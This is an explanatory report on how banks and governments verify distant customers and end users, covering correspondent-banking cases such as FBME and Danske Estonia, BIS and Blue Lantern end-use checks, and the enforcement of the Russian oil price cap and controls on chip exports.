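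The British bank Lloyds TSB had done something similar by hand. From the mid-1990s until 2007, its staff deleted the names and addresses of customers and banks in sanctioned countries, chiefly Iran and Sudan, from payment messages, a practice investigators call "stripping". In January 2009 the bank agreed to forfeit $350 million to US and New York authorities as a result.

### Repairing the message

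In November 2009 SWIFT, the cooperative that runs the main network for messages between banks, introduced a new format for cover payments, the MT202 COV. It has fields for the customers at both ends, so a correspondent can screen a cover payment much as it would a serial one. This removed the easiest way to hide a customer, but only when banks use the format honestly, since a bank can still disguise a customer's payment as an ordinary transfer between banks. The satellite-bank method never depended on the format, and BNP Paribas's payments for the Iranian-owned company continued for three years after the change.

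FATF's Recommendation 16 addresses the same problem through regulation by requiring transfers to carry information about the payer and the recipient. A June 2025 revision clarifies which institution must put this information into the message and ensure that nobody alters it on the way. For cross-border payments between individuals above 1,000 dollars or euros, FATF (2025) lists name, address and date of birth as the standard information. Financial institutions will also have to use tools against fraud and error, such as checks that the recipient's name matches the account.

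Under the revised rule, the chain starts with the institution that takes the customer's instruction and ends with the one that holds the recipient's account or pays out the cash (Mayer Brown, 2025). An intermediary can't shorten the chain by treating itself as the sender, the way BNP Paribas did when it replaced a client's name with its own.

A bank may still be unable to see the customers behind a payment when payment firms settle in bulk. Suppose the customers of one payment firm owe the customers of another $1 million and are owed $900,000. The two firms can settle with a single payment of $100,000. That payment doesn't have to carry information about the underlying transactions, although the rule still applies to each of them. A bank that handles only the $100,000 sees one firm paying another, much as it would have with an old cover payment.

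Countries have until the end of 2030 to put the changes into effect. In draft guidance open for consultation between June and August 2026, FATF (2026) already warns that virtual account numbers can also be misused to obscure where a payment comes from or goes to. These look like ordinary account numbers but redirect the money to a different account, which may be in another country.

Better payment messages help most when the first bank knows its customer and somebody later in the chain wants to hide that customer. They help much less when the first bank has bad information. A payment message can meet every requirement by naming a shell company, its registered address and its bank, without the correspondent learning who owns the money. Deutsche Bank, one of the largest processors of dollar payments for foreign banks, had two respondents with this problem.

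### FBME

FBME was a private bank with its headquarters in Tanzania and more than 90% of its business in Cyprus. Its decades-long relationship with Deutsche Bank began at Bankers Trust, an American bank that Deutsche Bank later bought (Fortune, 2020). Willkie's *Deutsche Bank settles AML failings with New York state regulators* (2020), which summarizes a 2020 order by New York's financial regulator, reports that the relationship involved 478,379 transactions worth more than $618 billion. The transactions averaged about $1.3 million each, for a bank with assets of about $2 billion.

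FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Against FBME Bank Ltd* (2016), the final rule that cut FBME off from US banks, describes what lay behind those payments. FBME recruited customers through outside agents, some of them abroad, that it called Approved Third Parties. A 2013 audit by the accounting firm KPMG found that the bank had never tried to make sure these agents had adequate controls, a check that Recommendation 17 requires. Nobody had inspected the first link in the chain, which ran from an owner to an agent, from the agent to FBME and from FBME to New York.

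The central bank of Cyprus found further problems when it examined FBME's branch there in 2014. FBME had accepted false information about who owned some high-risk customers, and defended this on grounds of confidentiality. It had also let customers put the bank's address on wire transfers instead of their own, so a correspondent's software would have found a real address in the right field. By June 2014 FBME had finished reviewing only 3% of its files on high-risk customers. One customer, a front company for a Syrian research centre under US sanctions, used its FBME account to send payments through the United States.

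FBME contested much of this, arguing that its policies complied with European and Cypriot rules, that the Cypriot authorities discriminated against it, and that it had acted on its auditors' recommendations. A US court blocked FinCEN's first version of the rule in 2015, partly because FinCEN had not disclosed enough of its unclassified evidence, and FinCEN had to reopen the matter before issuing the rule again. The KPMG audit that found the agents unchecked also concluded that FBME "basically fulfills" the requirements. A correspondent that asked to see FBME's policies could easily have been satisfied with them.

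When FinCEN acted, Deutsche Bank was the last major Western bank that still had a correspondent relationship with FBME, according to OCCRP's *Deutsche Bank Fined for Dealings with Epstein and Money Laundering Banks*, which draws on the New York order. Other large banks had evidently chosen not to do business with FBME. The order faulted Deutsche Bank for neglecting warning signs about FBME.

### What Danske Bank Estonia told its correspondents

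The Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, earned more than half of its profits from customers who lived outside Estonia. Many of them lived in Russia, and many operated through shell companies. Between 2007 and 2016 the branch moved about $160 billion for these customers through accounts at three US banks. The Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* for Danske's guilty plea describes how the US banks tried to find out who the customers were.

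The Justice Department does not name the three banks. The one it calls US Bank 1 stopped serving the branch in 2013, the same year as JPMorgan, according to Fortune. US Bank 1 did most of what FATF would later recommend. It visited the branch, asked about its controls, queried individual payments and followed up on the answers. Danske rarely refused to answer, and US Bank 1's employees thought the branch replied promptly, but many of the replies were false.

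| When | What US Bank 1 asked | What Danske replied | The facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | To stop helping suspicious customers rearrange their business, and for news of automated monitoring | It gave customers no such advice, and new software would arrive by the end of 2009 | Branch staff had admitted the practice in September, and executives had cancelled the move to the group's computer system |
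| December 2011 | Whether it had more information on a certain shell company or its affiliates | No | The company's owner had three other accounts at the branch |
| February 2012 | To send no more of that company's payments | The company no longer had an account | The owner carried on through three other shell companies |
| April 2013 | How it managed the risks of its foreign customers | With automated monitoring, visits to clients and a ban on outside agents | It had no automated monitoring for money laundering and routinely used agents abroad |

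In the first exchange, during a visit in September 2008, branch employees explained that when US Bank 1 queried a customer, they would advise the customer to divide its business among two or three companies to avoid attracting the monitoring system's attention. US Bank 1's requests for information had therefore been helping customers avoid further requests. After US Bank 1 objected, executives in Copenhagen claimed that it had misunderstood, and that splitting up a business made it more transparent.

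Some of the branch's customers were themselves intermediaries, unregulated financial firms that sent money on behalf of people the branch could not identify. In February 2014 Danske's internal auditors reported that the branch lacked full information on the clients behind its Russian intermediaries and so couldn't establish where the money came from. Even truthful answers to US Bank 1 would have identified only the firms, not their clients.

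Supervisors had a similar difficulty. In 2012 the Danish regulator passed Estonian concerns about the branch to Danske, whose head of compliance replied by repeating a memo the branch had written about itself, without checking it. In April 2013 he told colleagues that the Danish regulator was "very worried" because the regulator had assured US authorities that Danske met Danish requirements. The Estonian regulator had reported as early as 2007 that the branch's written policies mostly complied with the law but the branch followed them only "formally".

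In the summer of 2013, US Bank 1 decided to end the branch's account. To protect its relationship with the rest of Danske, it let the branch close the account voluntarily within 90 days. This made it easier for Danske to find a replacement. Danske told another American bank, US Bank 3, that it wanted to concentrate its payments among fewer providers, and did not mention that US Bank 1 had raised concerns. US Bank 3 asked for an overview of the branch's customers and for confirmation that its controls met Danish standards. A Danske employee warned internally that the bank would not be able to confirm this. Danske misrepresented the branch's controls to US Bank 3 and got the account.

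US Bank 1's refusal was private, so it didn't warn the next bank. Officially, the customer had left voluntarily. About $40 billion more passed through the United States for the branch's foreign customers from 2014 to 2016, after a senior employee had reported his suspicions to Danske's management. Danske pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit bank fraud in 2022 and agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion, according to the Justice Department.

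### What Deutsche Bank knew

Missing information was less of a factor in Deutsche Bank's trouble with the Estonian branch. The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* of July 2023 records that the bank's American subsidiary cleared more than $267 billion for the branch between 2007 and 2015. The Justice Department's figure of $160 billion is lower because it covers only the branch's foreign customers. The New York order, which OCCRP quotes, reports 1,638,844 transactions, with at least $150 billion traced to Russia and other former Soviet states.

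Deutsche Bank consistently rated Danske's Estonian branch as high-risk. Bloomberg's *Danske, Deutsche Ignored Estonia Risks in Lucrative Setup* (2020) reports that it gave the branch its highest risk score, ten, in 2010. The branch's clients also prompted many suspicious-activity reports, which banks file with the authorities. Senior compliance staff raised serious concerns in 2013 and 2014, and in September 2014 a compliance director recommended closing the account if matters got worse. Deutsche Bank had worried that dropping the branch might endanger its wider business with Danske, but it ended the relationship in October 2015.

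The monitoring that FATF recommends in place of checking each customer had therefore shown by 2010 at the latest that the account was dangerous. Nobody needed the names of the real owners to see this. Deutsche Bank lacked a strong enough reason to act while the account, and the relationship with the parent bank, still made money.

Authorities have not agreed on how much blame Deutsche Bank deserves. German prosecutors closed their investigation for lack of evidence, though they fined the bank €13.5 million for filing suspicious-activity reports late (Willkie, 2020). New York's regulator fined it $150 million in 2020 for failings that included its dealings with FBME and Danske. The Federal Reserve added about $186 million in 2023, of which $46.2 million was for the Danske relationship and the rest for slowness in fixing problems that earlier orders had identified. Danske's lies are in principle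 a defence for its correspondents, but a weaker one for Deutsche Bank, which had already given the branch its worst possible score.

The Nordic bank Nordea, which also dealt with the branch, seems to have asked very little. Winston & Strawn's *NY DFS Enters Consent Order Requiring Nordea Bank Abp to Pay $35M* describes a New York settlement under which Nordea paid for failings that included its dealings with Danske. Nordea did not collect specific customer due diligence data on the Estonian branch until several years into the relationship, and an audit around 2015 found that Nordea had no formal agreements with its correspondents about money-laundering controls.

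### Closing accounts instead of checking them

Critics of these penalties argue that they make banks close accounts they should check instead. FATF calls this "de-risking", which it defines as ending or restricting business with entire countries or classes of customer to avoid risk instead of managing it. If a small respondent's account earns a correspondent $40,000 a year and proper monitoring costs $60,000, the correspondent will close it even if the respondent is honest. When the penalty for missing something rises, the correspondent considers more monitoring proper, so fewer accounts are worth keeping.

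The number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, while the value of payments rose, according to SWIFT data analysed in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (2020), by Tara Rice, Goetz von Peter and Codruta Boar of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The number of banks fell more in countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit finance.

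That last finding partly supports both sides. Banks may have been leaving places where they faced a real danger of laundering money, and also places where it is most expensive to tell an honest bank from a dishonest one. FATF's review found several causes, including low profits, fines, the expense of complying with conflicting rules and confusion about whether banks had to know their customers' customers. Some banks closed accounts purely because the accounts earned too little. The experiment in which banks tended to turn away the shell companies they recognised as risky also suggests that banks were avoiding risk.

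When a bank closes a correspondent account, much of the harm falls on businesses that had no part in the decision. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) examines how exporters in emerging Europe fared when correspondent accounts closed amid stricter enforcement of financial-crime rules. Firms whose local bank lost its correspondent exported less. They made up only part of the loss by selling more at home, and their revenues and employment fell.

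FATF describes a "cascade" in which respondents close the accounts of their riskiest customers to keep their own correspondents. In the tyre importer example, Bank B might drop Bank A because it fears losing its account with Bank C, even though Bank C has never complained about Bank A.

Closing correspondent accounts can also make verification harder. A bank that loses its New York account may still be able to make dollar payments through a neighbouring bank that kept one. Its customers' payments then pass through an extra bank before reaching New York. They may arrive at the same correspondent that closed the account, which now has less information about those customers than before.

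Some closures are justified. US Bank 1 had good reason to drop Danske's Estonian branch, and probably should have done so sooner. But Deutsche Bank kept the branch as a customer for two more years, despite its having the worst possible risk score, partly because Danske was a valuable client. A small bank in a poor country has no such parent, so a correspondent can drop it at little cost.

FATF asks correspondents to try milder measures first, such as refusing particular payments, limiting the services they offer or giving a respondent time to correct its controls. Its guidance isn't binding, and each of these measures takes staff time that a small respondent's fees may not cover.

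## What do government end-use checks find?

In an end-use check, a government officer visits the declared user of exported goods. Before shipment, the officer tries to establish that the user is genuine. Afterwards, the officer tries to find out whether the goods arrived and what the user is doing with them. Export officials can therefore check on a distant customer themselves, whereas a correspondent bank with doubts about one can usually do little more than ask the bank in between. In the weather-institute example, an officer could ask the institute directly whether it had ordered any servers. The answer would expose the forged promise that the reseller, the distributor and the manufacturer had all accepted.

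BIS makes these visits for goods with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department makes them for arms. Most of what the public knows about the quality of BIS's checks comes from two 2026 audits by the Commerce Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog.

### From a shipping record to a rating

The first audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), sets out five steps:

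1. A BIS specialist searches shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky shipments, and proposes some of them for a check.
2. The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the officer arranges a date with the help of the US embassy.
3. The officer visits the user, looks for the goods and collects evidence.
4. The specialist records the results and recommends a rating, and a supervisor decides the final one.
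5. The specialist takes whatever action the rating calls for.

| Rating | What it means | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The user is using the goods as the licence and the rules allow | Nothing |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of a violation, such as diversion or unauthorised use | The specialist puts the parties on an internal watch list and opens a lead for investigators |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check, for example because nobody could find the company or it would not cooperate | The specialist puts the parties on the watch list and may nominate them for the public Unverified List |

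The watch list flags later licence applications for closer scrutiny. After an unfavorable check, BIS agents also visit the American exporter to find out what it knew, according to a second report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, from December 2024. If the exporter broke the rules unwittingly, the agents tell it what happened, which a BIS official called trying to "knowledge them up". Under a knowledge standard, the exporter can no longer plead ignorance about that customer afterwards.

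End-use checks usually come too late to stop the shipment that prompted them. The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year ending September 2025, but only 54 took place before the goods left, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. In the other 97% of cases, a bad result could only affect later orders or lead to a penalty.

### The checks related to Russia and Belarus

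The auditors found 676 checks from fiscal 2022 and 2023 in BIS's case system that the bureau had recorded as mainly about Russia or Belarus. BIS refuses licences to send high-risk goods to either country, so its specialists looked mostly for shipments to other countries that someone might send on to Russia or Belarus.

| Fiscal year | Favorable | Unfavorable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
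| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
| Both years | 544 | 38 | 94 | 676 |

About 80% of the checks were favorable, 6% unfavorable and 14% unverified. The unfavorable share rose from 1% in the first year to 7% in the second. Diversion may have increased as Russian buyers found new routes, or BIS may have become better at choosing whom to visit.

BIS had no consistent way of choosing which shipments to check. It issues targeting guidelines every year, but most of the eight specialists who handle these checks did not mention using them, and one was not familiar with them. The specialists went through millions of shipping records using manual searches and spreadsheets, a task one senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". One specialist looked at shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. None of the specialists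 had done a risk assessment for their region or kept records of why they picked one shipment over another.

The evidence from a check often did not reach the supervisor who rated it. The auditors reviewed 157 of the 676 checks and found that 111 of the files lacked shipping papers or evidence from the visit. When asked, specialists produced documents for 79 of those, but for seven they could find nothing, not even the officer's own report. Supervisors normally set the final rating from the officer's summary and sometimes never saw the photographs, emails or invoices behind it, so the officer's independent check reached them secondhand even within a single government bureau.

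The auditors reviewed all 132 unfavorable and unverified checks but only 25 of the 544 favorable ones, and they examined the paperwork without revisiting any users. Their review therefore gives little idea of how often officers approved users who were diverting goods.

BIS also followed up inconsistently. Seven of the 38 unfavorable checks had no investigative lead, though BIS officials agreed that each should have had one. Of the 94 unverified checks, 26 led to a prompt entry on the watch list, 53 to an entry at least 60 days late and 15 to no entry. The longest delay was 706 days, and specialists added 19 of the parties only after the auditors asked about them. In one case, a company supposedly based in Hong Kong did not answer BIS and had no premises there. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but no one nominated it. BIS supervisors blamed staff turnover for this, and BIS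 attributed the watch-list delays to the workload from the new sanctions.

Formal enforcement was even slower. BIS opened 290 cases on exports to Russia or Belarus during the review period and had closed seven, too few for the auditors to assess. Such cases generally take four to five years.

Some of these faults dated back to at least 2020, when an audit found that specialists used different methods to choose which shipments to check. BIS promised written procedures, but the guides it produced explained how to enter data and gave little help with deciding whom to visit.

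### The checks in China and Hong Kong

The second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), examined on-site checks after shipment to China and Hong Kong. BIS approved 642 of these checks between fiscal 2020 and 2024, when American companies sent about 9.35 million exports there, or roughly one check for every 14,600 exports. The number of checks varied widely, from 62 in 2022 to 238 in 2023.

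Ninety-nine of the 642 checks were still open in BIS's case system months or years after approval. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, which concerned goods worth about $1.75 million. The public version of the audit report omits descriptions of the goods at BIS's request. For most of the other 76 checks, the visit had taken place but the specialist had not submitted a rating for the supervisor to approve. BIS guidance allows ten days for this when the result is favorable and five when it isn't. Half of the 76 checks had been open for more than a year.

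A delay like this can cancel the benefit of the visit. Thirteen of the late checks had found something unsatisfactory, but no one had added the parties to the watch list, and five should have produced an investigative lead but did not. Meanwhile, the Chinese companies could apply for more American goods without the extra scrutiny. BIS managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors. The managers' software cannot alert them to overdue checks, so they would have had to open each file to find them.

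BIS accepted both of this audit's recommendations, to monitor checks more closely and to report regularly to the official in charge of enforcement. It objected to the finding that it had not acted adequately against violations in China, saying that end-use checks are just one part of its enforcement work. The auditors replied that the checks are its main way of verifying that users still have the goods and are using them as intended.

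### Why these figures are not violation rates

According to both audits, BIS checks less than 1% of exports. BIS objected, with some justification, that most American exports fall outside its jurisdiction or pose no threat to national security. The 9.35 million total includes goods such as soybeans, and no officer needs to check how buyers use those.

The ratings also don't show how common violations are, because BIS tries to visit the users it has most reason to suspect. In an invented example, 100,000 shipments go to a country in a year, 2,000 of them contain sensitive goods, and buyers divert 100 of those 2,000. BIS visits the recipients of the 50 most suspicious shipments and finds ten diversions. It has checked 0.05% of exports and found a violation in 20% of its checks, while the actual rate of diversion among sensitive goods is 5%. Neither the 0.05% nor the 20% shows that BIS missed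 90 of the 100 diversions.

BIS nevertheless cited its results as proof that the checks work. It told the auditors that almost 20% of its checks for diversion to Russia and Belarus had not been favorable. More than two-thirds of those were unverified, meaning the officer had not established whether anyone broke the rules. A BIS official had also told the Senate staff that about 25% of all the bureau's checks are unfavorable or unverified. If both figures are right, the Russia and Belarus checks had these results slightly less often than BIS's checks in general.

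BIS could learn more by choosing a small share of its visits at random from shipments of sensitive goods. If random visits found problems 5% of the time and targeted ones 20%, the specialists would clearly be adding something, whereas equal rates would mean they were adding little. But every random visit would take an officer's time, and BIS has few officers. It rejected even the milder recommendation that it work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a numerical goal would push staff to rush their visits. The auditors pointed out that BIS already sets annual targets for the number of checks.

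### Blue Lantern, the checks on arms exports

The State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which is smaller than BIS's, covers weapons and other defence articles that American companies sell abroad directly. In fiscal 2025 the department began more than 390 checks in 82 countries and closed more than 350, of which 27% were unfavorable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a law firm's summary of the latest annual report. The unfavorable share was 30% of the 226 checks closed in fiscal 2022, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End Use Monitoring Report*, and more than a third in fiscal 2024.

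These rates look much worse than BIS's 6% for Russia and Belarus, mainly because the two agencies use "unfavorable" differently. The State Department applies it to foreign parties that refuse to cooperate or that nobody can find, while BIS would normally rate such parties as unverified. The fairer comparison is with BIS's combined share of unfavorable and unverified ratings, which was almost 20% for Russia and Belarus and about 25% on average.

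| Reason for an unfavorable finding, fiscal 2025 | Cases |
|---|---|
| The party refused to cooperate | 55 |
| Officials had damaging information about the party or considered it unreliable | 29 |
| Officials could not confirm that the party had ordered or received the goods | 20 |
| Officials could not confirm that the party existed | 9 |
| The party had no secure storage | 5 |

These reasons add up to 118, but 27% of 350 is only about 95, so some cases presumably had several reasons. In 84 of the 118, officials had failed to establish something rather than found evidence of wrongdoing. That is 71%, the same as in BIS's Russia-related checks, where 94 of the 132 bad results were unverified. In both programmes, most bad results mean that officials still don't know what happened to the goods.

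The State Department also breaks its results down by region, but the rates change sharply from year to year. Between fiscal 2024 and 2025, the share of checks with unfavorable results fell from 41% to 22% in Europe and rose from 17% to 50% in South and Central Asia. The rise in South and Central Asia probably means little, because the region had only about 4% of the checks begun in 2025, or roughly 16 visits.

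Blue Lantern officials can also check a buyer after the department has approved a sale but before the goods leave. If the result is unfavorable, the department can refuse the licence or remove the party from it. BIS can seldom do this because it does few of its checks before shipment, and many goods it controls need no licence for most destinations.

### What a visit can establish

A visit is best at exposing a user that does not exist or never ordered the goods. Forged papers won't help an evader if an officer goes to the address and finds a flat above a restaurant. A visit can also show that the goods arrived. If an officer finds the servers in the institute's machine room and their serial numbers match the shipping papers, that is stronger evidence of delivery than any chain of attestations could provide.

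But the officer has confirmed this only for the day of the visit. The institute could sell the servers the following week, and the favorable rating would stay on file. A later visit is more likely to reveal a resale, but by then the goods may be beyond recovery. Perhaps without intending to, the specialist who looked back five years favored detecting resales, while the one who looked back 12 months favored recovering the goods.

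The host government and the company also know that the officer is coming, because an American official cannot enter a building in another country without their consent. A dishonest user can prepare by borrowing equipment or, as prosecutors allege in a case involving servers made by the US company Super Micro, by staging the inspection. If the government or the company refuses a visit, the check counts as unverified, which may hurt an honest company whose government blocked the visit as much as a dishonest one that avoided inspection. The sponsors of a House bill, whose text appears on Congress.wiki, warn that inconclusive checks can lead BIS to put companies on watch lists by mistake.

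The Senate staff describe checks at distributors as well as at end users. A distributor that has already resold the chips can show the officer only its sales records, so the officer must rely on its word for who has them now. Even at the right factory, the officer cannot count components, such as chips, that have been soldered into finished products and sold.

### Officers, software and money

During the Russia audit period, BIS had 11 export control officers and one analyst posted in ten locations abroad. Sentinel teams, pairs of agents who travel from the United States, covered the countries outside the officers' territories. A team usually makes 25 to 30 checks a week, or five or six each working day, which leaves little time to go through a company's accounts. According to the Senate staff, BIS could check users in a country covered by Sentinel teams only once every two or three years.

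BIS did not always make more checks where the risk of diversion was higher. The Senate staff found that it made five checks related to Russian diversion in Armenia in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and none in Georgia. Exports to the two countries from the four chipmakers that the staff studied had nearly doubled between 2021 and 2022, and by 2023 exports to Armenia were almost 12 times their 2021 level. In total, the Senate staff counted 1,304 checks related to Russian diversion in fiscal 2022 and 2023. This is nearly twice the auditors' count of 676, probably because the auditors included only checks that BIS had recorded as primarily about Russia or Belarus.

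BIS has since made more visits. Its officers abroad made about 1,620 of the 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025, compared with just over 1,400 the year before. There were 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Each would have made about 135 checks that year on top of other duties, such as dealing with local governments and companies. GAO reviewed BIS's checks on exported firearms and listed potentially conflicting duties, unfilled posts and limited training among the problems.

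Underfunding explains these weaknesses less clearly than BIS's defenders suggest. The Senate staff concluded that Congress had not given BIS enough money to do its job. After inflation, the budget for its main export control work had stayed essentially flat since 2010, while licence applications doubled from about 20,000 in 2012 to more than 40,000 in 2023. But GAO reported in June 2025 that BIS's funding had roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, a figure that covers the whole bureau and apparently isn't adjusted for inflation. More than half of the 182 positions that BIS gained went to a new office that has nothing to do with export controls, while its enforcement arm grew by 76 positions to 247, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025). GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many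 staff it needed.

Old software wastes some of BIS's limited staff time. Its core systems date from 2006, and the one that holds the end-use checks cannot search the text inside documents. In the separate licensing database, some searches need an exact match, so a search for "Inc." can miss a company entered as "Incorporated". BIS told the Senate staff that modernising its systems would cost about $100 million. When auditors proposed that it study the cost of automated targeting, BIS declined, saying it was already working on such tools and would introduce them as money became available.

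BIS has asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal 2027, up from $235 million in 2026, and wants 40 more export control officers abroad, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. That would let BIS make many more visits. It would do less to reduce delays after the visits, when some finished checks waited a year for a specialist to submit a rating.

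## How did sanctioned goods and oil get past certificates?

Officials can visit only a small share of the buyers of controlled goods, so since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments have also tried to make companies police one another through signed documents. They did this on a very large scale to enforce a cap on the price of Russian oil, involving companies from traders to tanker insurers. They also relied on documents to keep Western electronics out of Russian weapons. A chipmaker often knows only what its distributors tell it about their customers.

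### The oil price cap

The Group of Seven countries and their allies wanted Russia to earn less from its oil, but they wanted the oil to keep flowing so that world prices would not jump. Their companies insured and carried much of the world's seaborne oil, which gave them some influence over the price. From December 2022, American companies could provide services for shipping Russian crude only if the buyer had paid $60 a barrel or less, as Davis Polk's *Russian oil price cap takes effect* explains. The EU and the UK applied the same limit under their own laws.

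Many of the companies that had to obey the price cap never saw the price of the oil, so OFAC sorted them into three tiers. Freehill Hogan & Mahar's *Client Alert on Russian Oil Price Cap* (2022) describes these tiers for shipowners.

| Tier | Typical companies | Do they see the price? | What they rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oil traders, commodity brokers | Yes, in the ordinary course of business | Invoices, contracts and receipts |
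| 2 | Banks that finance a cargo, ship agents | Sometimes, if they ask | Price documents where practicable, otherwise an attestation |
| 3 | Shipowners, insurers | Not regularly | An attestation from the customer or policyholder |

Suppose a trader buys a cargo of Russian crude and hires a Greek tanker whose owner has liability cover from a P&I club, a mutual insurer owned by shipowners. The trader signs an attestation to the tanker's owner that the price was within the cap, and the owner signs another to the club. The club is therefore relying on the trader's claim, passed on by the owner. Only the trader, who holds the invoice, has direct evidence of the price, and the trader also gains the most by lying about it.

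A company that collects these attestations in good faith gets a safe harbour from strict liability, according to Thompson Hine's *OFAC Updates Its Guidance on the Price Caps on Russian Oil* (2024). Without it, few insurers would have covered Russian cargoes, since they would have been liable for a price they could not see. But the safe harbour removes most of an insurer's reason to check the price, because a false attestation protects the insurer as well as a true one does, as long as nothing makes the insurer suspicious.

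### An attestation for every voyage

At first, an insurer could accept a single attestation for the whole life of a policy. A shipowner could promise in January to respect the price cap on a cargo that would not be priced until October. OFAC tightened the rule in December 2023. Companies without direct evidence of the price then needed an attestation each time a ship loaded Russian oil, and shipowners needed it before loading began, according to Seward & Kissel's *OFAC Tightens Enforcement of Russian Oil Price Cap With Revised Guidance*.

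This gave the insurer more documents but no new evidence of the price. It mainly helped investigators, who can compare an attestation for one cargo on one date with that day's market price and the ship's movements. A trader who lies about several cargoes also signs a separate false statement for each one.

OFAC also targeted a way of disguising the price. Evaders had been hiding above-cap prices in opaque freight and insurance charges, according to Sam Finkelstein on the legal site JD Supra. For example, if the cap is $60 a barrel, a seller might invoice $60 for the oil and $15 for shipping that costs $6, so the buyer has really paid $69 for the oil. Under the 2023 guidance, companies that know the separate costs must share them on request with companies further along the chain. The shipowner could then check part of the price independently, because it knows what it charged for freight. But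 it would have to ask for the figures first, and it might lose the voyage if the answer was implausible.

Insurers can check where a ship went more easily than what its oil cost. The London insurer West P&I told its members that it would not assist a ship carrying Russian oil unless the member had submitted an attestation and a report on the voyage. Members must report every call at a Russian port, whatever the cargo, and the insurer may then ask for itemised costs. It can check reported port calls against tracking data, but it has no comparable source for a private sale price.

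British Tier 2 and Tier 3 firms, such as shipowners and insurers, can also report a UK Tier 1 firm that has not confirmed that it is notifying the government of its trades. OFSI's *Russian Oil Services ban*, a page from the Treasury office that enforces UK sanctions, includes a form for these reports. The form can alert officials to missing paperwork, but it does little against a trader who files complete but false papers.

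### What is known about false attestations

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many attestations are false, and one would be hard to produce because the evidence is in contracts between traders outside the coalition. Individual breaches are better documented. In October 2023 OFAC sanctioned the owners of two tankers that had used American service providers while carrying Russian crude, one cargo priced above $75 a barrel and the other above $80. These cases show that above-cap cargoes got through, but not whether the American providers had received false attestations or had failed to collect any.

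Evaders have also forged the documents that accompany the attestation. OFSI has issued an advisory on fabricated and falsified certificates of origin, which can make Russian oil look like another country's. If a forged certificate is accepted, the price cap doesn't appear to apply, so nobody asks about the price. In July 2026, *"Тіньовий флот" РФ продовжує користуватися фальшивими документами*, an article in the Ukrainian business outlet Ekonomichna Pravda, reported that Russian and Iranian tanker operators were still using fake websites that imitate African ship registries and maritime authorities. An insurer or port official who looks up a ship's registration on such a site may believe they have checked it independently, even though the evader supplied the information.

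Most sellers have been able to avoid Western services, which is simpler than forgery. Tankers with obscure owners and non-Western insurance, often called the shadow fleet, can carry oil at any price without anyone in the coalition asking for an attestation.

### The cap in late 2026

The UK lowered its price cap on Russian crude from $60 to $47.60 on 2 September 2025, according to OFSI's *UK Maritime Services Ban and Oil Price Cap Industry Guidance*. By the summer of 2026 the EU's cap was $44, but it was due to rise automatically with world prices, which had jumped after Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. Verhelst's *EU proposes freezing Russian oil price cap* (2026) reported that the European Commission had proposed suspending the adjustment. In July the member states agreed to hold the cap at $44 for 12 months, according to New Vision's *EU locks in oil price cap in new round of Russia sanctions*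 (2026).

Russia's main export crude, Urals, sold for about $110 a barrel in mid-September, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia Rebuilds Shadow Fleet After Western Interceptions* (2026). Eleven tankers with room for some ten million barrels passed through the English Channel in two days that month. For a full ship of average size in that group, the difference between the market price and the $44 cap comes to about $60 million. When the market price is below the cap, a seller loses nothing by attesting honestly. At these prices, a seller that wants European insurance must either lie or give up most of the value of its cargo, so it has a strong incentive to use the shadow fleet instead.

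The EU has responded by trying harder to identify the ships and the companies behind them. By 12 November it had listed more than 690 shadow-fleet vessels, which may not enter EU ports or receive services, according to FleetLeaks' *EU Sanctions Target Russian Refineries, Shadow Fleet* (2026). Four days later it added 12 people and 101 companies and other organisations in banking, finance and energy (Council of the EU, *Ukraine*, 2026). The new listings cover shipowners, vessel managers and insurers, according to Schuler's *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions* (2026).

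Listing ships depends less on attestations, because a port can check a ship against the list without trusting the trader, but it still prompts evasion. Western governments have begun intercepting individual tankers, and the Robert Lansing Institute's *Russian Flag as a Shield* (2026) argues that Moscow is reorganising the fleet's legal, insurance and corporate arrangements in response, including by using the Russian flag for protection. A ship that openly flies the Russian flag is easier to identify but may be harder for another country to board.

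### Western chips in Russian weapons

The electronics in Russian weapons are small, cheap and often also used in civilian machines, so they are much harder to track than an oil tanker. Typically, a chipmaker sells to an authorised distributor, which sells to a trader in a country where the sale is legal. The trader, or a company it supplies, then sends the chips to Russia. In December 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to the Commerce Department about reports that Russia's military was still getting Texas Instruments parts through front companies in Hong Kong, according to Fortune (2024).

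Investigators who take apart Russian weapons have found many such parts. An expert told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that Ukraine's anti-corruption agency had documented 2,797 foreign components by February 2024, of which 2,007 (72%) were of US origin. Conflict Armament Research (CAR), which traces captured weapons to their suppliers, found that a growing share of the American chips dated from after the invasion.

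Between January and October 2023, Russia imported $8.8 billion of the goods its weapons makers most wanted, in more than 800,000 transactions averaging about $11,000 each. Even a moderately thorough check could use up the profit on a sale of that size, and BIS could inspect only a tiny fraction of the sales. The Senate staff concluded that controls could not work without much more effort from the companies.

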